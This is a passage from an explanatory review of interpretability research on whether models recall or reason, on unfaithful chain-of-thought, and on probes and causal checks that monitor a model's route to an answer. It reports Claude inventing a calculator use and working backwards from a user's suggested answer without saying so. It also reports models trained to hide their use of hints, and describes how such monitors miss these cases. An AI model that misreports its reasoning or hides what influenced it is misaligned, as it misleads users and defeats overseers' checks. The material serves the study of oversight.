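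Broader tests give similar results. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured how long people need for tasks that a model gets right half the time without written reasoning. For GPT-5.5, that time was about three minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a figure of probably 15 to 40 minutes for Astra on the same set of tasks, with much better results especially on multi-step lookups. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. These figures also reflect some plain recall as well as reasoning, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge.

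Older models may have done poorly on two-step lookups partly because they retrieved the middle fact too late. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models often retrieve this fact correctly but do not use it in their later layers. A transformer normally runs each layer once per token. If the model retrieves "Texas" in a late layer, the layers that could have supplied its capital may already have run.

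Some newer models run their middle layers several times. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes an experimental model whose time horizon without written reasoning rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three, but whose scores on tests of factual knowledge did not improve. Extra passes seem to help a model use the facts it already has without adding new ones.

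So a correct answer to a two-step question is better evidence of two-step reasoning than it was in 2024, at least for the strongest models and for facts that are rarely linked. For common pairs such as Dallas and Austin, it is still weak evidence, because a model that can reason in two steps may also have learned the direct association.

### Both routes in one answer

The attribution graph that Lindsey and colleagues made for the Dallas question contains both the path through Texas and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

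In their California experiment, "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so the direct connection favoured Austin, yet the model answered "Sacramento". The two-step path through the state was evidently strong enough to override the direct association.

However, the experiment does not show how much each path contributed to the original answer. The researchers suppressed Texas and also promoted California, which is a stronger intervention than only removing the middle step. To find out whether the direct connection was enough by itself, they would need to suppress Texas without adding California and check whether the model still answered "Austin". To find out whether the path through Texas was enough, they would need to block the direct connection and leave Texas alone. If the model still answered "Austin" in both tests, each path would be sufficient, and neither could be singled out as the one that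 produced the original answer.

### Can activations separate recall from reasoning?

Tracing every answer in this way would be slow, so a signal in the activations that takes little computation to read would be useful. Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify the four PRISM scenarios from causal tracing results. It was right 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the language model, compared with 25% for guessing. This is encouraging, but the network was trained on clean examples and was never given a case like Lindgren's to classify. It may also have learned to distinguish invented names from famous ones. Causal tracing also takes a lot of computation, since it needs a separate run for each state that researchers restore.

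A probe that reads the activations from a single run would be much faster. Hong and colleagues reported in 2025 that a single direction in a model's activations separates questions that call for reasoning from those that call for memory. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, with 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length. The direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations:

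d = mean(h for mathematics) − mean(h for trivia)

Here h is the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. Each question's score is its position along that direction:

s(x) = (h(x) − μ) · d / |d|

where μ is the average state over the training questions. At the best layer, this score separated the groups with an AUROC of 1.00. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random case from one group above a random case from the other.) A probe with access to all 1,024 dimensions did no better.

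But a classifier given only the words of the questions reached 0.991. Mathematics problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary, so the direction could be tracking the topic. Nabi therefore treats the labels as kinds of task and makes no claim about how the model solves them. The direction does not show whether an answer about Lindgren was recalled or guessed from the name, since the prompt is the same in both cases. It also would not show how a model solves sums, which count as reasoning here even though models can solve them with a collection of heuristics.

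The direction also changed with further training. Nabi compared the original model with a version that someone else had trained on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. New probes still separated the groups perfectly, but the old and new directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.453, equivalent to an angle of about 63 degrees. Two random directions in a space this large would be almost perpendicular, so the new direction kept part of the original one. An overseer who relied on the original direction would have to check it again, and probably refit it, after each round of training.

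Disabling parts of a model gives more direct evidence of separate mechanisms. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, 2025) looked for parts of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that were more active on either recall or reasoning questions. Disabling the recall parts reduced recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling the reasoning parts reduced reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Disabling random parts reduced both by about 2%.

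Partly separate mechanisms would be expected to produce this pattern, but the evidence is thin. The study used only 30 questions of each kind, so the drops amount to at most four or five answers. Most answers survived, so the disabled parts were not essential to them. It is also unclear where the mechanisms are. Fartale and colleagues attribute reasoning mainly to deeper layers, yet the layers that consistently favoured reasoning in their cross-validation were 1, 2 and 18 out of 28. Some of their reasoning questions also supplied the facts in the prompt, whereas answering a two-step question from memory requires recall at both steps.

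A better test would keep the wording the same and vary only how the model reaches its answer. Researchers could invent people with Swedish-sounding names and teach a model that some of them were born in Sweden, but teach it nothing about the others. If the model then answered "Sweden" for everyone, a probe could not separate the two groups by topic, wording or answer. The probe might still detect only that some names were familiar, so the researchers would also need people whom the model had read about without learning their birthplace. Even then, a probe that worked on newly taught facts might fail on facts from the original training, since models' success at combining facts differs so much between the two kinds.

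## Written reasoning: computing, guessing and working backwards from a hint

Models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer a hard problem. The steps help because everything a model has written becomes input for what it writes next, and an overseer can read them. But a model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59, but it had used a different method.

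Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the same model arrived at one value in each of three longer pieces of reasoning. It computed one value, apparently guessed another, and got the third by working backwards from an answer the user had suggested.

### Three values from Claude 3.5 Haiku

One problem required the square root of 0.64. The attribution graph showed the model computing the square root of 64, which gives the digit 8. The written step matched the computation.

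Another problem required cos(23423), which the model cannot work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had no access to one, and gave a value. The graph showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making a claim without regard for whether it is true. They add that their graphs are incomplete, so they cannot rule out a computation they missed. For example, the model might favour some digits because cosines are often close to 1 or −1.

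The last problem needed the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model was going to multiply the cosine by 5. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for the 5, which came from both the problem and the model's own phrase "Multiplying this by 5", together activated features for 4/5 = 0.8. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, and multiplying by 5 then produced the user's answer. Lindsey and colleagues call this motivated reasoning.

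They tested this account by suppressing each group of features in Claude itself. Suppressing any group reduced the activity of the groups that depended on it. An answer beginning with 8 became less likely when they suppressed the features for 4/5 = 0.8 or those that promote the digit 8. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 also moved the answer away from 0.8.

The researchers then changed the suggested answer in both the cosine and square-root prompts. In the cosine problem, the reasoning consistently ended at the number the user suggested. In the square-root problem, the model always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the right final answer, despite some second-guessing. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can run this test, and it is enough to show that the suggestion caused the cosine answer. The graph also shows that the model used the suggestion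 in a division that the written reasoning left out.

Lindsey and colleagues describe the example as somewhat artificial. They also had a clear guess about what they would find, which an auditor looking for unknown problems would not have. They could not explain why the model attended to the suggested answer, because their method takes attention patterns as given, but they suggest that features for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, may be involved. They also ask whether unfaithful reasoning leaves signatures that generalise across prompts, which automatic classifiers could detect.

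### Three targets for a classifier

A classifier needs a definite target, and "unfaithful reasoning" could refer to several. Three of them are easy to confuse:

- Correctness is whether a step is right.
- Cause is whether the hint produced the answer, so that the model would have answered differently without it.
- Disclosure is whether the text reports what produced the answer.

The table applies them to Claude's three values and to an invented fourth case, in which the model writes "You got 4, so I will take the cosine to be 0.8".

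| Case | Is the value right? | Did the hint cause it? | Does the text report the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root, with a suggested answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cosine, without a suggestion | Probably not | There was no hint | No |
| Cosine, with a suggested answer | To one decimal place | Yes | No |
| Cosine, with the suggestion acknowledged | To one decimal place | Yes | Yes |

In radians, cos(23423) is about 0.755, so the value Claude derived from the hint happens to be correct after rounding. A detector that looks for wrong steps could easily fail to flag it. A detector that looks for hint-driven answers should flag both of the last two cases, although only one misleads the reader. A detector that looks for undisclosed causes should flag the claim about the calculator, which involved no hint.

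The targets often occur together. A misleading hint produces wrong answers, and a model that invents a justification may make mistakes in it. A classifier can therefore score well on one target by detecting another, and then fail when only one of them is present.

### Detecting wrong steps from the shape of a graph

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, built a classifier for correctness. Their method, circuit-based reasoning verification or CRV, examines problems that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has solved in written steps. It has four stages:

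1. The researchers replace each of the model's MLPs with a transcoder, a substitute trained to give the same output using more interpretable features.
2. They build an attribution graph for each step and keep the parts that account for most of the influence on the output, for example 80%.
3. They reduce the graph to a list of numbers, such as how many features are active, how strong they are, which layers they are in and how densely they connect. The list also includes the model's confidence in its output.
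4. A standard classifier, which combines many small decision trees, learns to predict from these numbers whether the step is correct.

The classifier therefore uses the shape of the computation and no labels for what the features mean. The team tested it on true-or-false expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics word problems. For the two artificial sets, they kept a step only if a larger language model and a program agreed on whether it was correct. The larger model labelled the GSM8K steps, and the researchers reviewed a substantial share by hand. The table gives AUROC for detecting wrong steps.

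| Test problems | Best competing method | CRV trained on the same kind | CRV trained on one other kind | CRV trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.46–0.62 | 0.65 |
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.55–0.70 | 0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44–0.57 | 0.71 |

The competing methods used either output probabilities or internal activations. Ordinary probes on a step's average activations scored only 0.53 to 0.56, so the graphs contain information about errors that these probes did not extract.

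That information is mostly specific to one kind of problem. In five of the six tests on a kind of problem it hadn't been trained on, CRV did worse than the best competing method. Training on all three kinds restored most of the performance, which helps an overseer who already has labelled errors from every kind of problem that will come up.

Even on familiar problems, CRV raised many false alarms. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it had to flag 37% of the correct ones in arithmetic and about 80% in the other two sets. Only 0.2% of the true-or-false steps were wrong, so catching 19 of the 20 errors in 10,000 such steps would also mean flagging about 7,900 correct ones.

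The graphs were more useful for diagnosing a known error. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Llama correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding the remaining 7. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers traced it to a highly active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and let the model continue, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by amplifying a feature that was too weak. Zhao and colleagues selected these successes as examples, and they present the repairs as a proof of concept. They also consider CRV too computationally intensive to be a practical verifier.

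A classifier of this kind is unlikely to flag the cosine value that Claude got by working backwards from a hint. Claude correctly divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, but its mistake was using that division to answer a question about a cosine.

### Probes for answers that came from a hint

Probes take much less computation than attribution graphs, and researchers can train them to detect what caused an answer instead of whether it is correct. In a March 2026 experiment, researchers gave multiple-choice questions from four public collections to three open models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They asked each question with and without a hint favouring one option. The hint was a statement that an expert had chosen that option, a fabricated earlier reply in which the model chose it, or a metadata tag marking it as correct.

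The researchers sorted the responses by comparing the two answers:

- A motivated response gives the hinted option, although the model chose another without the hint.
- An aligned response gives the hinted option, which the model also chose without the hint.
- A resistant response does not follow the hint.

Motivated and aligned responses end in the same answer, so an overseer cannot tell them apart from the answer alone. For the expert and metadata hints, the researchers also discarded every response whose reasoning contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They trained probes on the model's activations from just before it began its reasoning and from just before it gave its final answer. For comparison, they told another language model, GPT-5-nano, how they had inserted the hint and asked it to judge from the prompt, reasoning and answer whether the hint had been decisive.

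At the end of the reasoning, the probes separated motivated from aligned responses better than GPT-5-nano did, by a large margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. Before the reasoning began, the probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the full text. Picking out motivated responses from both of the other groups in advance was harder, and the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82.

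The timing of a probe can greatly affect what it finds. For Qwen, on one collection with the expert hint, the researchers trained further probes to read which of four options the hint had named. At one middle layer, accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to the 25% expected from guessing halfway through, and 95% at the end. The model may return to the hint as it settles on an answer.

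The researchers trained and tested a separate probe for each combination of model, question collection and hint type. The scores therefore measure how well a probe detects a familiar type of hint on new questions, and do not establish that it would detect a new type. The researchers consider less explicit forms of bias untested.

A probe might also detect something that accompanies the use of a hint rather than the use itself. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, measured this in a similar experiment. They took mathematics problems that a model had answered wrongly, suggested the right answer, and kept the responses that switched to it without mentioning the suggestion. They compared these with responses to problems the model had solved unaided. Probes separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.75 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.84 in Qwen-2.5-7B.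 But probes given only the question scored 0.65 and 0.66, and a classifier given only the text of the reasoning scored 0.61 and 0.75. Much of the signal could therefore come from the difficulty of the problem. The scores were similar with a differently worded hint, which supports the method but does not test whether a probe trained on one wording works on the other.

These labels also overstate how often the model needed the hint. When Angdembay and colleagues gave it one more attempt without the hint, it solved 59% of the problems on which it had supposedly needed help. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so an answer can change between runs by chance.

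Repeated runs give a better estimate of the hint's effect. Suppose that a model gives the hinted answer in 90% of runs with the hint and 60% of runs without it. If the hint never turns the model away from that answer, the share of hinted answers that depend on it is

(0.90 − 0.60) / 0.90 = 1/3

More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not show which answers belong to that third. An overseer would still have to look inside the model to find out whether a particular answer is one of them.

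### Early decisions and gradual influence

A probe can sometimes predict a model's final answer from its activations before the reasoning begins. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), such probes reached an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. Shifting the activations along the direction the probe had found also changed many answers. However, the researchers applied the shift throughout the response, including at the final answer, so part of the effect may have come from pushing the model directly towards certain words.

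An early prediction is not enough to show that a model relied on a hint, because the model may also settle on an answer immediately when the question is easy or when it recalls a fact. It may then write reasoning that supports the answer but wasn't needed to reach it. That reasoning could be a poor account of how the model reached the answer, even though nothing in the prompt misled it.

A hint can also influence an answer that the model has not yet settled on. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways this could happen. The hint might produce one obviously bad step, change how the model frames the question at the start, or bias how it weighs the evidence near the end. It might also slightly bias many sentences that each look reasonable. To tell these apart, the researchers restart the model from different points in its reasoning and measure how the distribution of answers changes.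 A detector that looked for a backward step like Claude's division could miss a bias spread across many sentences.

### Detecting text that misreports the route

People can also judge whether a piece of reasoning seems faithful. For FaithCoT-Bench, human annotators read and labelled responses from four language models. Angdembay and colleagues analysed 1,303 of these responses, separating right answers from wrong ones.

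| Final answer | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| Wrong | 281 | 233 | 45% |

Most of the responses labelled unfaithful ended in wrong answers. Predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong would give an AUROC of about 0.70, and none of the automatic text-based or probability-based measures that Angdembay and colleagues tested did better. Among the wrong answers, none of those measures was detectably better than chance. The annotators probably knew which answers were right, which may have influenced their labels.

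GPT-4o-mini, which read each response without seeing the correct answer, did better, with an AUROC of 0.78 overall. Its AUROC was 0.83 among right answers and 0.68 among wrong ones, so it would help an overseer less when the model being checked had made a mistake.

One common measure of faithfulness pointed the wrong way. It removes each written step in turn and records how much the probability of the final answer changes:

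F = (1/T) Σ | P(answer | all steps) − P(answer | all steps except i) |

T is the number of steps. A high score is supposed to mean that the model used its reasoning, but on the human labels this measure had an AUROC of 0.35, so unfaithful reasoning tended to score higher than faithful reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem can fill in a missing step, whereas a model that invents a justification may have nothing else to support its answer. The measure would then track how much the answer depends on the text, not whether the text describes where the answer came from.

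Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, used attribution graphs on the same collection. For each sentence, their method, CIE-Scorer, selects a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. It builds a small graph from these tokens and compresses the graph into a vector. It then compares the sequence of vectors with a second sequence, made from the model's average activations for each sentence. The method treats a large mismatch as evidence that the text is unfaithful.

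CIE-Scorer classified 69% to 78% of responses correctly across the four subject areas, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model that used a detailed marking scheme. When Shen and colleagues retrained CRV on faithfulness labels, it reached 68% and 63% in two areas and ran out of memory in the others. Selecting tokens reduced peak memory use by about half. CIE-Scorer transferred well between some subjects, but it generally kept less than half of its usual F1 score in tests that involved mathematics. The F1 score combines the share of unfaithful responses a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right.

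CIE-Scorer measures mismatch less directly than its name suggests. Both sequences it compares come from the model's internal activations, and it is trained to assign larger distances to responses labelled unfaithful. It is therefore a classifier trained on people's judgements of the text. It may reproduce those judgements well, but they do not confirm what happened inside the model. The reported accuracies are also calculated over right and wrong answers together, so some of the success could come from detecting wrong answers.

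Probes give further evidence that the targets need separate detectors. Angdembay and colleagues used them to distinguish faithful from unfaithful reasoning among wrong answers in Llama and among right answers in Qwen, with AUROCs of about 0.7. Probes for one kind of answer did not work on the other.

They also trained probes on reasoning that models wrote after being told to justify a given answer. These probes worked on the instructed examples in all seven models tested, but did not transfer to the human labels in the two models where the team checked. Probes trained on hint-driven answers transferred in part. When trained on mathematics problems, they detected unfaithful reasoning among Llama's wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.62, although every hint-driven answer in the training data was right, but they failed in Qwen. When trained on logic questions, they worked in Qwen but failed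 in Llama. Cause and disclosure may share some internal signal, but it was too inconsistent for a detector of one to replace a detector of the other.

### When the cause is missing from the text

Even with the full text and a known hint, it can be hard to decide whether the model disclosed what caused its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Any written account of a large computation leaves most of it out, so an account that omits the hint may be incomplete without containing false steps. A mention can also mislead, because a model may bring up the hint in a final check after reaching the answer independently. Searching for the word "hint" would not distinguish this case from one where the hint led to the answer. Penalising certain words in the reasoning during training could make the search even less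 useful, because the model might stop mentioning the hint while still being influenced by it.

In 2026, researchers repeated an earlier set of hint tests on thirty models. Ten were from Anthropic, which had described such tests as no longer informative for its recent models. Every model sometimes switched to a wrong answer that a hint suggested, although the newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones. All thirty were more likely to disclose using a hint when it was wrong than when it was right, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of that gap came from problems that a model could solve without the hint, and removing those problems reduced it to 19 points.

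These percentages depend on who judges the text. Claude 3 Opus found disclosure much less often than Claude Opus 4.8 did when judging the same responses. For many recent models, companies release only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit a mention of the hint that was in the original.

In ordinary use, an overseer doesn't know which part of a prompt to suspect. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of model behaviour by changing the input and observing the response. It found that interpretability tools gave no improvement over reading the transcript alone, whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning first. The March probes had outperformed a reader, but they were trained on examples that identified the hint they were supposed to detect.

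Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, tried to detect hidden use of a hint without training the detection method on examples of it. They trained Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints without mentioning them, and it answered 98% of questions correctly with a hint and 38% without. They then applied transcoders made for the original model and looked for activations that the transcoders could no longer reproduce. This located new computation in layers 20 to 23, but the part specific to hints was about a tenth of the total change. The method could not distinguish reading a hint from harmless changes in the format of the answers.

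## Checking at run time that the known mechanism was used

Most detectors for hint-driven reasoning have to learn from examples of the hint they should catch. An overseer who cannot anticipate what will go wrong could instead find the mechanism a model uses when it answers correctly, then check each new answer for signs of that mechanism. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) proposed two checks of this kind. Both rely on the assumption that a model can only answer a task correctly and consistently if it has a systematic way of solving it. If so, an answer produced in another way would be less reliable, even if it looked normal.

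### Locating a variable in the network

Both checks need a proposed algorithm for the task, with at least one named intermediate variable. For the indirect object task, Huang and colleagues used a two-step algorithm. It first determines whether the name that isn't repeated came first or second in the sentence, then outputs the name at that position. The intermediate variable V is this position, either "first" or "second".

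A network rarely keeps such a variable in a single neuron. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for a set of directions in the residual stream that together carry it. The method is an interchange intervention in which training decides what to swap:

1. Take two prompts that the model answers correctly, a base and a source, and run the model on both.
2. At a chosen layer and token, replace the part of the base's vector that lies along the candidate directions with the same part of the source's vector.
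3. Let the base run continue, and compare its output with the answer the algorithm predicts after such a swap.
4. Adjust the directions to make the predicted answer more probable, and repeat with other pairs. The model's own weights stay fixed.

The swap in the second step is

h* = h(base) + QᵀQ (h(source) − h(base))

where h is the vector at the chosen location and the rows of Q are the candidate directions, all perpendicular to each other. Multiplying by QᵀQ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along those directions.

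Suppose the base is "Then, Alice and Bob were working at the school. Alice decided to give a book to", where the answer is the second name, "Bob". In the source, Mary and John are working at the store and John gives something, so the answer is the first name, "Mary". If the directions carry only the position, the base run should now output "Alice". An output of "Mary" would mean they carry the name itself.

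Huang and colleagues trained the directions on 10,000 pairs. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best location for the position was in layers 9 to 12, at the second mention of the repeated name. The circuit in GPT-2 small also detects the repetition at that mention. They tried several numbers of directions and settled on 256. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes a variant called Boundless DAS that learns this number during training.

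### Counterfactual simulation

Once the researchers have found the directions, they can use them on a new input whose route is unknown. The first check, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the new input and store the part of its vector that carries V.
2. Insert that part into K verified inputs, which are inputs the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Count how often the output is the one the algorithm predicts for that value of V.

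The score for a new input x is

score(x) = (1/K) Σ [output of verified input i with V from x = predicted answer for i]

where the bracket is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. Another version averages the probability of the predicted answer instead of counting matches. Using several verified inputs matters because the rest of each sentence also affects the output, and averaging reduces the influence of any one sentence.

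Suppose the new input is "Then, Mary and John were working at the store. John decided to give a drink to", and the model answers "Mary". V should be "first". The table shows an invented result for four verified sentences.

| Names in the verified sentence | Giver | Usual answer | Predicted answer with V = first | Output after the insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | Alice |
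| Carol and David | Carol | David | Carol | Carol |
| Emma and Frank | Emma | Frank | Emma | Frank |
| Grace and Henry | Henry | Grace | Grace | Grace |

Three of the four outputs match, so the score is 3/4 = 0.75. The last sentence is weak evidence. Its answer was already the first name, so an insertion that did nothing would also have matched. Only the other three test whether the inserted value can change an answer.

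Huang and colleagues allow the value of V to come either from the new sentence or from the model's answer to it. The choice makes no difference when the answer is right. But suppose the model computes the wrong position, "second", and then uses it in the normal way to answer "John". Inserting this value into the model's runs on the verified sentences makes it output their second names. The score is then close to 0 if the value of V comes from the new sentence, and close to 1 if it comes from the model's answer.

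The version based on the sentence catches the mistake, but someone must first work out the right position, and that person could then check the answer directly. The version based on the model's answer doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, but it can pass a wrong answer that the usual mechanism produced.

### Value probing

The second check, value probing, avoids the extra runs. Researchers train a linear probe to read the value of V from the directions that DAS found, using only inputs the model answered correctly. For a new input, the score is the probability the probe gives to the likeliest value:

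score(x) = max over v of P(V = v | the part of x's vector that carries V)

If the probe gives 0.98 to "first" and 0.02 to "second", the score is 0.98. If it gives 0.55 and 0.45, the score is 0.55. A low score can mean that the vector lies between the two values or outside the region the training examples covered. Unlike an ordinary correctness probe, this method doesn't learn from examples of right and wrong answers, and a model that has clearly computed the wrong position will still get a high score.

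### Results under changed conditions

Huang and colleagues tested the checks on five tasks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Besides the indirect object task, the model had to decide whether a price lay within a range, name the country of a city, answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU (which covers 57 subjects), and follow an instruction not to reveal that it recognised passages from Harry Potter. The researchers fitted each method on ordinary prompts, then tested it on two altered versions of each task that lowered the model's accuracy without changing what it had to do. They scored each method by its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, using test sets with equal numbers of each.

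Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten altered settings. The table shows six of the ten settings. The confidence column gives the best of four scores based on output probabilities, and the probe column gives the results of a correctness probe on the last token of the prompt.

| Task and change | Output confidence | Correctness probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, names in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
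| Price range, different currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Country of a city, prompt in Japanese | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Multiple choice, distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

The correctness probe often did well until the prompts changed. On the price task, it scored 0.955 with ordinary prompts and 0.627 with a new currency symbol. It had apparently learned features that correlated with correct answers in the training prompts but did not help produce them. Value probing was less consistent than counterfactual simulation. It scored 0.870 on price prompts with typing errors and 0.611 on the Chinese names.

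Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence grew as the prompts became less familiar. In one version of the city task, each prompt began with two solved examples from the same country. With Vietnamese examples, the model was right 89% of the time, and the best confidence score (0.933) was about equal to counterfactual simulation (0.932). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation was almost unchanged at 0.931.

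As with CRV, even a good check would raise mostly false alarms where errors are rare. On the longer Harry Potter passages, the model followed its instruction 96% of the time. A check that flagged 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones would flag about 3.6 wrong answers and 9.6 right ones per 100 answers.

### Why multiple-choice questions are harder

On ordinary MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, slightly below the best confidence score of 0.810. When the researchers changed the option labels from letters to words such as "Alfa" and "Bravo", a correctness probe did best, with 0.784.

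Huang and colleagues attribute this to how little they knew about the mechanism. Questions on international law and abstract algebra share only the multiple-choice format, so the algorithm for MMLU has just one variable, the position of the chosen option. They located it at the last token of the prompt in layer 17. The model may have largely settled on an option before that point. It could have recalled the answer, worked it out or guessed from the wording. All three would set the same variable, so finding it intact is very weak evidence of which one the model did.

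An earlier variable would be more specific to one route, but it may not show whether the computation succeeded. The researchers found some representations in early layers that strongly affected the output but poorly predicted correctness under changed conditions. They suggest that the model computes these easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. A route monitor needs a variable late enough that a failed computation would disturb it, and early enough that other routes would bypass it.

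The price task also shows that one algorithm may not cover every correct answer. The algorithm checks that the price is above the lower limit and below the upper limit. Huang and colleagues noticed that if the first check fails, the model may answer "no" without making the second. This is valid, since one failed check is enough for a "no", but a monitor that required both checks would flag it. The algorithm would need a separate branch for such prices, much as Pîslar and colleagues divided their sums between several causal models.

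### What the checks require

The largest share of the work comes before the model is in use. Somebody has to propose an algorithm, confirm that the network roughly follows it, and supply pairs of prompts for which the correct answer after a swap is known. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes a method that can work without the curated pairs. It performs about as well as DAS when both have the same data and training budget, but does worse on a benchmark of facts about cities and other entities. For tasks with no proposed algorithm, an overseer would need a different standard, such as comparison with a trusted set.

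Neither check needs examples of wrong answers, which helps when failures are rare or hard to collect. But counterfactual simulation is slow. Generating an answer of N tokens takes about N passes through the model, and checking it with K verified inputs takes N × K more. The researchers used 98 tokens for the price task, so checking one answer with 16 verified inputs would take 98 × 16 = 1,568 passes. They did not run the check on a 70-billion-parameter model because it would have needed too much computation. Value probing takes about half as many passes as generating the answer, and can sometimes work from the prompt alone.

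### A follow-up on computer code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) applied both checks to models that judge their own programs. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b wrote solutions to programming problems, then answered "Yes" or "No" to whether each solution was correct. The researchers ran the programs to see which verdicts were right. They used the verdict as the variable and located it in six directions. The table shows how well each method identified right verdicts when the programming language was the same as in training and when it was different.

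| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Correctness probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen3-Coder, value probing in a new language scored 0.042 higher on average than the best method that did not use the located variable, and the difference was statistically reliable. It also did as well as counterfactual simulation, which needed 16 extra passes for each verdict. Value probes on six random directions scored only 0.48 to 0.61, so the gain came from the directions DAS had found, not just from using fewer directions. For gpt-oss, neither check was reliably better than the alternatives.

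The results were worse when the kind of problem changed. After training on competition problems, none of the trained methods for Qwen3-Coder beat guessing on practical tasks that used software libraries (AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.49). The advantage in new languages came mainly from recognising problems on which the model was an unreliable judge. When Campos and colleagues compared only verdicts on the same problem, the trained methods for Qwen3-Coder scored about 0.62. A method that recognises hard problems is useful for deciding where to focus testing, but it gives little evidence of how the model reached a particular verdict.

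Huang and colleagues found that directions that controlled the output more reliably tended to predict correctness better, up to a point. In later layers of gpt-oss, however, Campos and colleagues found directions that controlled the verdict in 91% to 95% of swaps, but value probes on them scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language. A model can use the same variable to express both sound and unsound verdicts. Successful swaps also do not prove that the model normally uses those directions, because an inserted value can sometimes affect the output through a path that is inactive in ordinary runs.

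### Predicting correctness and identifying the route

Both studies scored their checks by whether the model's answers were right. AIMS's *OOD-Prediction*, a catalogue entry for the data Huang and colleagues released, lists 142,805 prompts, each labelled by whether the model answered correctly. The labels don't record how the model reached its answers, so the results cannot show how well the checks identify the mechanism it used.

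Scoring by correctness would even penalise a perfect route monitor. Suppose that a model gives 100 right answers, 90 of them by the usual mechanism, and 100 wrong answers, 20 of them by the usual mechanism. A monitor that always identified the route would give a score of 1 to the usual mechanism and 0 to anything else. AUROC counts a tie as half, so the monitor's AUROC for correctness would be

(0.9 × 0.8) + ½ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.85

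The missing 0.15 comes from right answers by another route and wrong answers by the usual one, although the monitor classified them all correctly.

A high score for correctness doesn't show that a check identifies which mechanism the model used, either. The score on Chinese names was 0.997, but the model's errors there may have come from computing the wrong position, computing it too weakly, or not using position at all, and only the last of these is a change of mechanism. Features can also predict behaviour without helping to cause it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found attention patterns that predicted how small models would generalise to new inputs, even though causal tests suggested that the patterns suppressed that behaviour.

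A variable can also be present in a run without being used. Counterfactual simulation copies the value from the new run into verified runs and measures the effect there, but it never changes the new run itself. A high score therefore means that the new run contained a value that other runs could use. The new run's answer could still have come from a parallel mechanism, as in the Dallas example.

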